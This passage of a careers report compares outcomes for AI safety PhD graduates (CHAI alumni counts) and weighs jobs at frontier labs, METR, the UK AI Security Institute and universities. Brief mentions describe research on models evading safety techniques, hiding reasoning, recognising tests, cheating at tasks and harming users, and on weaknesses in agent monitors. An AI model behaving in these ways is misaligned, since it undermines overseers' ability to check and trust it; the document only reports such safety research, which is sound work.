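With p = 1/3 and n = 15, the interval runs from 15% to 58%, so the list is consistent with one CHAI student in six ending up at a frontier lab or with more than half doing so. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the formula treats each person's choice as independent, and people who have shared an office for years tend to recruit one another. The empty row for government is also weak evidence, since by the same formula it fits any probability up to about 20%.

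The list may also be out of date. CHAI still shows seven students who began in 2019 or 2020 as enrolled: Micah Carroll, Arnaud Fickinger, Rachel Freedman, Cassidy Laidlaw, Aly Lidayan, Jessy Lin and Yuxi Liu. They would now be in their seventh or eighth year, well past Berkeley's target of five and a half years, so some have probably left. If all seven have, the share of former students at frontier labs could be anywhere from 5 out of 22 (23%), if none of the seven is at one, to 12 out of 22 (55%), if all of them are.

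### Checking the entries

Other pages show that at least two people are listed in the wrong place. Carroll, one of the seven, is on leave from the Berkeley PhD and works on OpenAI's safety team, according to MATS's page *Micah Carroll*. Personal websites can also be out of date. On Carroll's, the text still describes him as a fifth-year student, but someone who started in autumn 2020 was in their fifth year in 2024–25, so the text must be at least a year old.

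The other is Scott Emmons, who finished a PhD under Stuart Russell but whom CHAI lists among its affiliates rather than its alumni, with a job at Google DeepMind. FAR.AI, which Emmons co-founded, gives the same job in its profile, *Scott Emmons*. In the MATS profile, also titled *Scott Emmons*, Emmons is independent and describes Google DeepMind as the most recent employer. The MATS profile must be the newest of the three, because it is the only one that describes the Google DeepMind job as over.

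Two others, Chan and Filan, may not have the degree. CHAI's entries still describe them as doctoral students, though both have jobs elsewhere and may well have finished since the entries were written. A funder who paid for their training will want to count them, but a comparison with the Taulbee Survey, which covers only people who earned the degree, should leave them out until someone checks whether they finished.

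The table shows how these corrections change the count. "Everyone who left" means the original fifteen plus Carroll and Emmons. The last column leaves out Carroll, Chan and Filan.

| Destination | CHAI's alumni list | Everyone who left, present job | Everyone who left, first known job | Graduates only, present job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
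| University, faculty post | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| University, postdoc | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other company | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Frontier-lab share | 33% | 35% | 35% | 36% |

The share at frontier labs changes little from column to column. This is partly luck, since Carroll added one to the lab count and Emmons might have added another at a slightly earlier date. The six remaining long-enrolled students matter more, because the corrected share could be anywhere from 26% (6 out of 23) to 52% (12 out of 23) depending on where they went.

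There are probably more mistakes. Kurutach's entry lists Cruise, a self-driving car company, as the employer, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so that job may be gone too.

### First jobs and later ones

Five of the seventeen have moved to a different kind of employer since their first known job. Fisac worked at Waymo before becoming a professor at Princeton. Gates went from a postdoc at Stanford to FAR.AI, Gilbert from a postdoc at Cornell Tech to running a company, and Milli from a postdoc to Meta. Emmons left Google DeepMind to work independently. Six people had their first known job at a frontier lab and six work at one now, but the two groups are not identical.

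All three graduates who took postdocs after the PhD have since left universities. A survey of first jobs would have counted each of them as staying in academia, which is a good reason to give postdocs their own row. Three people are too few to predict what the 62 AI postdocs in the Taulbee Survey will do, and Karthika Mohan and Erdem Biyik, who came to CHAI as postdocs with PhDs from elsewhere, did become professors.

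The year in which people started seems to matter as well. CHAI gives a starting year for 14 of the 17:

| Started | Frontier lab | Nonprofit | Faculty post | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2016–2020 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All three professors started their PhDs before CHAI existed. None of the nine people who started later is a professor so far, and five of them work at frontier labs. If the three faculty posts had gone to random people among the 14, all three would have landed in the earlier group only about 3% of the time. The difference in frontier lab employment could more easily be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 24% of the time.

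The 3% is easy to overinterpret. Dividing the graduates at 2016 is natural, but with so few people, one can nearly always find some pattern after looking at the data. The later group has also had less time to become professors, and Fisac's example shows that people can go to a company first and a university afterwards. Still, the professors on CHAI's list are its earliest graduates, which matters to anyone counting on CHAI to produce the next generation of advisors.

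### Comparing CHAI with the benchmark

It is hard to tell whether CHAI sends more people to industry than AI departments in general, because the Taulbee Survey has no category for nonprofits. A department whose graduate joins METR has to choose between "industry" and "other". Departments listed only four of the 463 AI graduates in 2024 under "other", so either very few went to nonprofits or departments filed them under industry.

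The industry share of CHAI's graduates depends on how nonprofits are counted. Of its 14 graduates, seven went first to a company, five to a university and two to a nonprofit. If the nonprofits count as "other", they fall outside the AI Index's three sectors, and industry's share is 7 out of 12, or 58%. If they count as industry, it is 9 out of 14, or 64%. The AI Index's figures for 2017 to 2024, roughly the years when these graduates finished, add up to 2,357 new AI PhDs, of whom 1,652, or 70%, went into industry.

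At that rate, about ten of CHAI's 14 graduates would have gone to industry, and nine did on the broader definition. This comparison gives no sign that a safety group sends students to companies more often than other AI groups do, and no good evidence that it does so less often. The number at nonprofits, five of the 17 who left, looks unusual, but nonprofits are the one destination for which the survey has no comparison.

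### What they work on

Three of the six people at frontier labs are definitely on safety teams: Shah at Google DeepMind, and Toyer and Carroll at OpenAI. Milli, who has measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm, belongs to a group at Meta that studies AI and society. Most people in AI safety would put that work in a neighbouring field, though it may be valuable. CHAI doesn't name a team for Dennis or Watkins.

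The five graduates at nonprofits all work for organisations devoted to AI safety, but two of them have jobs supporting other people's research. Gates is head of community at FAR.AI, and Filan is a research manager at MATS. They would count as working in the field but not as researchers.

Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group, and Emmons, who does independent safety research, bring the number clearly still in AI safety to at least ten of the 17, or 59%. Counting work on robots that interact safely with people would add Fisac and Sadigh, for a total of twelve. The rest may do safety work that their entries don't mention. This is the relevant figure for a donor who wants more safety researchers, and it can't be worked out from a table of employers.

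### Other groups and the Buterin fellows

Several of the other safety groups are too young for a useful count. Hadfield-Menell's post at MIT began in July 2021, and a student who started that autumn would finish in early 2027 at Berkeley's pace. Zhijing Jin, who leads a group in Toronto, was still a funded PhD fellow in the class of 2022. A high proportion of the first few people to leave groups like these will have left early, so the first counts could be quite misleading.

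Counts from different groups also overlap. Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor, had three advisors who each had a research group, so adding up the alumni of all three groups will count him three times.

CHAI's own list also includes postdocs and research fellows. Of the three who have left, Biyik and Mohan are professors and Alex Turner is at Google DeepMind. Counting them with the doctoral students would raise the faculty share from 3 out of 15 (20%) to 5 out of 18 (28%), even though no more of the doctoral students had become professors.

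The Future of Life Institute pays for the Buterin fellows' PhDs and lists the fellows by name, but it gives few of their current jobs. It names eight fellows in the class of 2022: Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein. It gives a current job only for Jin, who is an assistant professor. For the other seven, it gives the university where they studied.

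Only one of the eight students in the class of 2022 has a known job, as a professor. Professors therefore make up 100% of the known outcomes, while the share of the class at frontier labs could be anywhere from 0% to 88%. CHAI lists Jenner and Treutlein as enrolled, but Treutlein's entry still describes a first-year student, so it dates from 2022 or 2023. A five-year PhD that began in 2022 would end in 2027, so some of the other seven may still be studying.

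The institute could easily fill this gap. Its fellows send a progress report every year, so it should know where most of them were when they last wrote. It has a particular reason to publish where they went, because it has decided that fellows who move to frontier labs do harm on balance. Two of the eight are also on CHAI's list of students, so a combined count should include them only once.

### Building a count for another group

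A careful person could do the count for one group in a day or two. The order of the steps matters, because someone who starts with the alumni page may use it to define whom to include.

1. List everyone who started a PhD with the group's advisors in certain years, including those who dropped out. University thesis records will supply the names of people who finished, and archived copies of the group's website will supply many of the others. A group has little reason to advertise a student who left unhappily after two years, so a current alumni list may leave out exactly the people a prospective student would most like to ask about.
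2. Choose a fixed point, such as three years after each person left, and record the employer at that point as well as the first one. Otherwise someone who left in 2017 has had nine years to change jobs and someone who left in 2025 has had one.
3. Find two sources for each person and work out how old each one is. Few profiles carry a date, but they often mention a year of study or an upcoming job that gives it away.
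4. Record the employer, the role and the team separately, and write "unknown" when the team is missing. Guessing that anyone from a safety group must be on the safety team would assume the answer.
5. Ask the people who are still unclear. Most will reply to a one-line email.

Outdated text on a group's page is useful for finding a graduate's first job. CHAI seems to update the headings of its entries more often than the paragraphs below them. Gates's heading lists FAR.AI, while the paragraph still describes the Stanford postdoc as starting in the autumn. Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director, is listed as managing director of Eleos AI Research in the heading and as an OpenAI employee in the text. Turner appears twice, once as a scientist at Google DeepMind and once as a fourth-year student at Oregon State. A program that collected job titles could easily pick up the wrong one.

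LinkedIn is the practical way to track larger numbers of graduates. Gross and colleagues used it to trace graduates' careers in their study of AI-written dissertations. But some people never update their profiles and others don't have one, and those people may differ from the rest. For instance, someone at a secretive government agency is less likely to list their job than a new assistant professor.

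Even perfect records from a single group would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that the true share going to frontier labs is about a third, and that someone wants to know it to within ten percentage points either way. The number of people needed is roughly:

1.96² × (1/3) × (2/3) / 0.1² ≈ 85

In CHAI's first decade, 17 doctoral students graduated or left without finishing, so it would take five groups of that size. Most safety groups are smaller, and they would have to agree on the same categories and cut-off date before anyone could combine their numbers.

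## Choosing between a company, a nonprofit, government and a faculty post

A graduate of a safety group can apply to all four kinds of employer in the same winter, but the employers hire on different timetables. Companies and nonprofits recruit throughout the year and often want an answer to an offer within a few weeks. University departments usually hire professors once a year, with applications in late autumn and most offers in spring. Someone who hopes for a faculty post may therefore have to turn down a company before hearing from any university.

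### Frontier labs

Frontier labs test what applicants can build and don't insist on a doctorate. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from early 2026, requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and all interviews are in Python. Applicants also name the teams that interest them, and Anthropic takes the application no further if none of those teams is hiring, so it helps to find out beforehand which ones are. The strengths listed in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* include success in programming contests and the ability to work without close guidance. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to people who have never worked on safety. A new PhD is competing with very good engineers, and the thesis helps mainly by showing that its author can design experiments.

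Work at a company is more collective than a PhD. Anthropic concentrates on a few large projects and prefers people who like working that way over those who like working alone. One of its sample projects is to train a model to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. OpenAI's alignment team has studied "confessions", in which a model gives an answer and then reports honestly where it fell short. OpenAI's agent safety team turns real cases in which an AI agent caused harm into training material. OpenAI expects both teams to get their methods into the models it deploys.

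Anthropic advertises $350,000 to $500,000 a year for the alignment job. OpenAI advertises $250,000 to $445,000 for alignment science and $380,000 to $500,000 for agent safety. The bottom of Anthropic's range is 75% more than its fellows would earn over a full year. Both companies also offer shares, which could be worth more than the salary or very little. Owning shares gives employees a personal interest in the company's success.

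Access to models is the main attraction of AI companies for many researchers. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, point out that lab staff use models months ahead of the public, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. This advantage may grow. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, cites a November Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think it safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. If the companies keep these models to themselves, most outsiders will never be able to study them.

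A lab's safety researchers get only part of its computing power, though. According to an article in Lawfare, critics accused OpenAI of giving alignment research very little of it, and the share is probably still small because the company has more profitable uses for its chips. Candidates may want to ask how much the team they would join gets.

Researchers at the labs do publish when the company agrees. Anthropic lists papers, blog posts and talks among the work of its alignment staff. OpenAI wants publishable research when the results advance the science of alignment more broadly, and the company decides when they do. Staff find it harder to criticise their company because they know commercial secrets and own shares. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to disparage the company.

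A company can disband its safety team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team, but the team's members are unlikely to be out of work for long. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers and find keeping them almost as hard as recruiting them. Even Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she co-founded, this summer.

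### Nonprofits

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, hires much as the labs do but often adds a work trial. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants may face a programming test, a paid take-home task, several interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* explains that it has also merged its research vacancies into a single application, so candidates needn't decide in advance whether they are engineers or scientists.

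The job in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is to run models on tasks, read transcripts for mistakes, and explain the results to companies, regulators and the public. Much of this is engineering and project management under time pressure. METR wants people who quickly find the small part of the work that yields most of the result, so the job would frustrate a graduate who hopes to spend three years on one idea.

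METR pays unusually well for a nonprofit. It advertises $286,000 to $503,000, a range that contains the whole of Anthropic's, although it can't offer shares. In 2024, it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The two jobs aren't identical, but the bottom of the range has risen by about 80% in two years, presumably because METR competes with the labs for the same people. Smaller safety nonprofits may pay much less.

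METR's access depends on agreements with AI companies. Its staff have tested models using internal information about training, and it has started placing researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents there, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. This is much better access than a university can offer, but the company sets the terms and could refuse further access if it disliked a report.

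METR publishes its evaluations, including results that companies may not welcome, but staff have to protect confidential information. It depends on continued funding, so a candidate should ask how many years its current funding will last. Staff can move to a lab easily because they already work with people there.

Visas complicate this choice for foreign graduates. METR can probably sponsor a "cap-exempt" H-1B, a work visa outside the annual limit, whereas most companies must enter their candidates in a lottery. That difference alone could decide the matter for someone whose student visa is about to expire. Someone who later moves from METR to a company will usually have to go through the lottery then.

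### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute recruits through up to six stages, from a screening call and a technical assessment to an interview with senior leaders. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed on 7 June 2026, advertised jobs on the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring still work when a model can recognise a test or hide its reasoning. Scientists need "good research taste", the skill that Gleave thinks a PhD teaches best, but the institute doesn't require a doctorate. It treats taking part in a programme such as MATS as a useful sign.

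Most of the institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. New staff on this team will probably start at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000. About half of that is a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary of £44,195. The institute also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension:

0.2897 × £44,195 = £12,803

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term research job in November 2026 at £46,415 to £52,494. The AI Security Institute pays far more than that, but far less than METR or the labs.

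Government used to be less popular with AI PhDs than academia or large companies. In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 254 recent AI PhDs from top American universities said where they might work. Three quarters would consider academia, 68% a large company and 31% government. They rated government jobs lower on professional growth, culture, technical challenge and control over their own research. The survey covered AI graduates in general, well before the institutes existed, so it is weak evidence of what safety graduates want now. The British institute seems to have had these complaints in mind, since it promises early responsibility and freedom to pursue research ideas without product pressure.

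The institute's strongest selling point is access to several companies' models, which no single lab can offer. Its staff test these models before release and can read the written reasoning of models from more than one company. Anthropic's researchers know their own model best, but they can't normally inspect an unreleased model from OpenAI. The institute's staff also review companies' safety arguments before release decisions.

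The institute's staff have opportunities to publish, and they brief companies and allied governments. As civil servants they must remain politically impartial, so someone who wants to campaign for a law would be better off elsewhere. They must also pass a criminal record check, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for counter-terrorism clearance, which normally requires a few years' residence in Britain. The institute can hire people of any nationality, but a graduate coming from abroad should ask about clearance before turning down another offer.

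The team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and works directly with the labs' safety teams, so its members will have little difficulty finding company jobs, though they may need approval for a job that creates a conflict of interest. More such posts are coming in Germany, which decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI security institute inspired partly by the British one, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

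### Faculty posts

Applicants for a faculty post send a research plan, a teaching statement and letters of recommendation. The department invites a few of them for a day or two of interviews and a talk about their research. In the United States, the person hired becomes an assistant professor, and the university typically decides whether to grant tenure after about six years. The job is less secure before that decision than outsiders tend to think, but tenure makes it the most secure of the four options.

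New professors spend much of their time teaching, applying for grants and recruiting students. Their own experiments often suffer, and the group's output depends increasingly on the students. But professors can choose any topic they can get funded, and can publish results that embarrass any company. Their access to commercial models is as limited as their students'.

In 2026 AI labs have also been hiring professors. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张, July 2026), a Chinese news report, relays a list compiled by The Information, a technology news site. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had both just joined Meta. Maissam Barkeshli had gone to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind. The trend reaches beyond computer science. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business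 school, worries about losing faculty to companies that have computing power and are about to go public, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor quoted in the Chinese report, expects most colleagues who go to a lab on leave to stay there. He would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with little equipment. Moving from a company to a faculty post is possible, as Jaime Fernandez Fisac did when he left Waymo for a professorship at Princeton, but candidates who keep publishing have a much better chance.

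These departures should create vacancies, but a department may fill them with people from other fields, or leave them empty if fewer undergraduates choose computer science. There appears to be no count of faculty openings for safety researchers in 2026. Only 8% of new AI PhDs went straight into a tenure-track post in 2024, so few graduates can rely on getting an offer.

Universities are also unlikely to outbid companies for researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) argues that they shouldn't try, because competing for stars on pay would take science further from a system in which researchers at every level can thrive. This is sensible for universities, but it means that graduates who choose one will have to accept lower pay.

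### What changes after leaving a university

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of that difference. It links researchers' published papers to US census records of their jobs and earnings, following 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. The share of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, the growth in departures by younger researchers came entirely from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. About 70% of all academics who left were still in industry within five years.

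The highest-paid 1% of researchers in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. In universities, pay for the top 1% rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised options and gains on shares, so the true gap is probably larger. Average pay in 2011–2021 was much lower, at $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women in industry, compared with $93,000 and $77,000 in academia. The academic averages include some doctoral students, so they are a poor guide to professors' pay.

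To estimate the effect of leaving, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from academia to industry with people who changed jobs within academia, matched by field, age and year. This is better than comparing leavers with those who stayed put, because everyone in the comparison was willing to move. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. Three years later, the differences were:

Earnings: exp(0.49) − 1 = +63%

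Papers per year: exp(−1.04) − 1 = −65%

Patents per year: exp(1.84) − 1 = +530%

The 63% gain is relative to the academic movers, who may also have received a rise. For scientists in all fields, the gain was 23%. The probability of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes it more likely that the job caused the change. But the method can't rule out that people who had tired of writing papers were more willing to leave.

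Some academic AI researchers hold more than one job. Their share rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, and these figures leave out most consulting.

Researchers in industry and academia also became less alike demographically. Between roughly 2001 and 2019, the median age fell from 39 to 37 in industry but stayed at 42 in academia. Women's share rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry. The American-born share of industry researchers fell by 5.5 percentage points, mostly because more researchers came from China and India.

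These figures are less useful for a safety graduate than they look. The study doesn't identify safety researchers, and it counts everyone outside colleges, universities and business schools as industry, so a move to METR would count the same as a move to Google. Young companies such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, couldn't have been among the old, large firms that attracted so many people. The data also end before ChatGPT, and so before most of today's demand for safety staff. Safety researchers at labs may publish more than other company researchers because openness is part of their job, or they may put more of their work into blog posts, which wouldn't count as papers, but nobody has measured either.

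### The dispute over safety work at frontier labs

A much higher salary is harder to accept because people disagree about whether the work does good. Many people in AI safety think it does, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thinks it usually does harm.

The first argument for joining a lab is access to the strongest models. Dangerous behaviour may appear in them first, so people who can use them are best placed to find it. Critics can answer that METR's researchers now work inside labs and that the British institute tests models before release. Researchers can also study many problems on models with public weights, as the institute did when it reproduced a case in which learning to cheat at tasks made a model misbehave more widely. These are good replies, but the outside access they describe reaches a few dozen people at most and depends on permission. This argument for joining a lab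 would become much stronger if labs stopped releasing their best models.

Supporters also argue that a safety method only matters if somebody puts it into the model, which requires people inside the company. This is plainly too strong for tests, since companies have included METR's measurements in the documents they publish with new models. It is much more plausible for training methods. A professor can publish a way of making models more honest, but someone at OpenAI has to adapt it to OpenAI's training process, find out what it breaks and persuade colleagues to keep it.

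Opponents reply that safety work can speed up the race to build more powerful AI, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell as well as safer. OpenAI's agent safety team has to reduce harmful actions while preserving the agents' ability to work autonomously, so its successes may well lead customers to trust agents with more work. The usual answer is that the company would pay for reliability anyway, and that without safety researchers it would fix only the failures customers notice. This depends on the team, since someone who tests whether a model deceives its overseers probably adds less to sales than someone who stops it from deleting a customer's files.

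Another objection is that a respected safety team lends its employer credibility. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this "align-washing". On this view, companies use alignment work to look responsible and so avoid stricter rules. The fear is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on whether lawmakers become less worried when they see a safety team. They may also become more worried when the team's researchers describe what the models do.

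One charge against labs is that they silence their critics. An employee with shares and a confidentiality agreement has strong reasons to keep quiet, and the field loses an independent voice. Yet Parekh's *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* (2026) describes two insiders who spoke out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a frank essay on the dangers in September, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit the industry over fears that nobody will be able to control the systems that labs are racing to build. Coxon's resignation made news partly because Coxon worked at Anthropic. But an employee can make that protest only once, and nobody knows how many colleagues have similar doubts and say nothing.

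The Future of Life Institute (FLI) judges a company partly by whether it pushes for strong, binding regulation, as FLI's pledge shows. If Anthropic, for example, began to campaign for such regulation, FLI's stated objection to working there would no longer apply, even if the company continued to race. FLI doesn't explain its judgement in its fellowship terms, so it is hard to tell how much weight it gives to speed, credibility or silence.

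People with similar training have taken different kinds of jobs. Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll joined safety teams at frontier labs, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Zhijing Jin became professors, and Lawrence Chan went to METR. People also choose jobs for the city, the colleagues or the offer they happened to get, so their choices don't show what they think of the labs.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas decided not to follow friends and colleagues who had left both universities for the labs. They made that choice because they worry that knowledge of AI is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. This argument differs from FLI's, since a person could think that safety research at Anthropic does a great deal of good and still want enough independent experts to judge it.

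Chandar, an economist, and Frazier, who studies AI law, argue for staying outside the labs, but their best evidence also supports joining one. If lab staff work with models months ahead of everyone else's, an expert who stays outside will fall further behind each year. An interpretability researcher would lose far more this way than Chandar or Frazier, who can do much of their work without those models.

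On the available evidence, the arguments about access and use show that safety research at a lab can be very valuable, but not that one more researcher adds much. That depends on whom the lab would otherwise have hired. The harms depend on this too, because a strong runner-up who took the job would have sped up the race and lent the lab credibility just as much. Other employers still lose the graduate, and their loss is largest where few people could do the job the graduate turned down.

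### One graduate with four offers

Suppose a graduate finishes a PhD at Berkeley in summer 2027 with a thesis on detecting when a model hides its reasoning, and has offers from a company, a nonprofit, a government and a university. The first three salaries are based on the advertisements. The professor's salary and the exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound are invented.

| | Frontier lab | METR | AI Security Institute | University |
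|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 plus shares | $286,000 | £90,000 ($117,000) | $150,000 |
| Best models available | The company's own, before release | Public ones, and internal ones by agreement | Several companies', before release | Public ones |
| Who mostly sets the topic | The company | METR | The team, with some freedom | The professor and the funders |

A graduate choosing on pay alone would join a company lab, unless they had signed FLI's pledge to donate half. The pledge would leave them $175,000 of a $350,000 salary before tax, and METR, a nonprofit, would pay much more than that.

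The choice also depends on what the research needs. If the method works only when a company builds it into training, the graduate should lean towards the lab. If the open question is whether it works on every company's models, the institute is the better place to find out. If the method needs another five years of theory before it can be used, the university is the natural choice, because the other three employers are unlikely to wait that long.

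Then there is the runner-up. Let g be the amount of safety research per year that the graduate would add at the lab, beyond what the next candidate would have done there. Suppose that the university's runner-up works on robotics and would have done no safety research. As a professor, the graduate adds 0.3 units a year for the first two years, while preparing courses and looking for grants, and then one unit a year, including research by students that wouldn't otherwise have happened. After T years, where T is at least two, the totals are:

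Lab: gT

University: 2 × 0.3 + (T − 2) = T − 1.4

They are equal when:

T = 1.4 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.3, the university catches up after two years, in autumn 2029. If g is 0.6, it takes three and a half years, and if g is 0.8, it takes seven, until autumn 2034. For someone who expects human research to stop mattering within two years, the lab job is the better choice whenever g is above 0.3. A graduate who believes the lab work would also speed up a dangerous race would subtract that harm from g. If the result is negative, the lab is the wrong choice at any T. The same calculation applies to METR and the institute, each with its own g.

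Graduates can learn something about g by asking each employer what will happen to the job if they turn it down. If the post would stay empty for a year, g is high, but if three equally good people are waiting, it is close to zero. OpenAI's willingness to hire people with no safety background suggests that the runner-up there may be an excellent engineer who doesn't know the field, which would make a safety PhD more valuable than the number of applicants implies.

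Other answers could also change the decision. The lab might refuse to let the graduate publish the continuation of the thesis. The institute might be unable to say when clearance will come through. The university might ask the graduate to teach three new courses in the first year, which would delay its break-even date.

The graduate could also ask the university for a later start, since departments often let a new professor defer for a year. They could spend that year at METR or the institute, learning how the strongest models behave, before taking up the faculty post.

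## How graduates' choices change the AI safety field

Graduates who become professors train more students and can contradict companies in public, while those who join companies tend to publish less. Some graduates start organisations that hire others. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from computer scientists in general and may not hold for AI safety.

### Replacing advisors

A graduate who joins a company may mentor interns or MATS fellows but usually doesn't supervise doctoral students. A safety group that wants to last therefore needs some of its graduates to become professors.

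Let s be the number of doctoral students a professor has at a time, y the years each student takes, and c the years the professor stays in the job. The professor produces sc/y graduates in all. If a share f of them become safety professors, they exactly replace the professor when:

f = y / (sc)

Suppose that a professor has six students at a time (an invented number), that each takes 5.5 years, which is Berkeley's target, and that the professor stays for 30 years. That makes about 33 graduates, of whom only one, or 3%, has to become a safety professor. The required share for other values is:

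| Years as an advisor | 3 students at a time | 6 students at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 18% |

To replace themselves, professors who leave for a company after ten years have to train new professors at three times the rate of those who stay for thirty. Losing advisors can therefore hurt a group as much as its graduates' preference for companies.

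About 8% of new AI PhDs in North America go straight into a tenure-track post. At that rate, a group of six would train enough professors to replace its own if they stay 20 years, but not quite enough if they stay ten. However, the 8% covers all of AI, and a new robotics professor doesn't replace a safety advisor. Three of CHAI's 14 graduates are professors, but only Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads an alignment group. One in 14 is 7%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 31%, so CHAI could be failing to replace its advisors or producing several times as many as it needs.

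A growing field needs more than replacement. The students who graduate this year started y years ago, when there were fewer professors to take them. If the number of professors grows at a continuous rate g and one in c leaves each year, the required share becomes:

f = (g + 1/c) × (y/s) × e^(gy)

One estimate puts the growth of technical AI safety staff at 21% a year, which makes g = ln 1.21 = 0.191. For the number of professors to keep pace, with six students each and c = 30:

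f = (0.191 + 0.033) × (5.5/6) × e^(0.191 × 5.5) ≈ 59%

No group comes close to that. In a field growing this fast, most mentors must be professors who change subject, as Stuart Russell did, or researchers outside universities.

The effect is also slow. Someone who becomes a professor in autumn 2027 will see their first students finish around 2033, which is too late to matter if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right. If AI progress is slower, this could become the largest of these effects. Russell trained Hadfield-Menell, whose former MIT student Stephen Casper is already a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to Tiku (2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Casper was in the 2022 class of Buterin fellows, so at least two of those eight fellows are now professors.

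### Professors who left in 2026

News reports from this summer name at least nine professors who joined AI companies in 2026. Tiku covers the economists and a mathematician in the Washington Post. Most of the others appear in a list by The Information that 张 relays on a Chinese news site. The source for Dawn Song is a June headline on the same site.

| Professor | Field | Company | Safety researcher? | University post |
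|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmi Koyejo (Stanford) | Trustworthy machine learning | Meta | Yes, broadly defined | Unclear |
| Bo Li (Illinois) | Security and trustworthiness of AI | Meta | Yes, broadly defined | Unclear |
| Dawn Song (Berkeley) | Computer security | Meta | Partly | Unclear |
| Jacob Tsimerman (Toronto) | Mathematics | OpenAI | Not before; joining its safety division | On leave |
| Rahul Jain (Southern California) | Reinforcement learning | Google DeepMind | No | On sabbatical |
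| Maissam Barkeshli | Physics | Anthropic | No | Unclear |
| Chad Jones (Stanford) | Economics | Anthropic | No | On leave |
| Anton Korinek (Virginia) | Economics | Anthropic | No | On leave |
| Alexander Imas (Chicago) | Economics | Google | No | On leave |

The judgements about who counts as a safety researcher are rough. Koyejo and Li study whether AI systems are reliable and secure, which overlaps with safety but isn't mainly about alignment. On a narrow definition of safety, none of the nine led an academic safety group.

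Tsimerman's move, by contrast, brought a mathematician into AI safety without taking an advisor from any safety student. He announced it minutes after winning the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Toronto has lost him, at least for now, so his move would appear as a loss in a count of professors leaving universities.

The clearest loss of a safety advisor came earlier, when Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor and one of Hadfield-Menell's three advisors, joined Google DeepMind. According to 李, she moved because she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety research on the strongest models. The same article cites The Atlantic's rough count of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

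It is hard to say how unusual the departures in 2026 are. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 211 AI professors leaving North American universities between 2004 and 2018, an average of 14 a year. Of these, 149 left for industry and 62 left to found start-ups. The 2026 list includes only four people from computer science departments, but it covers a few prominent companies and part of a year, and journalists are more likely to report on famous people. Joey Gonzalez at Berkeley thinks that departures have risen sharply this year, and he may well be right, but nobody has repeated Gofman and Jin's count.

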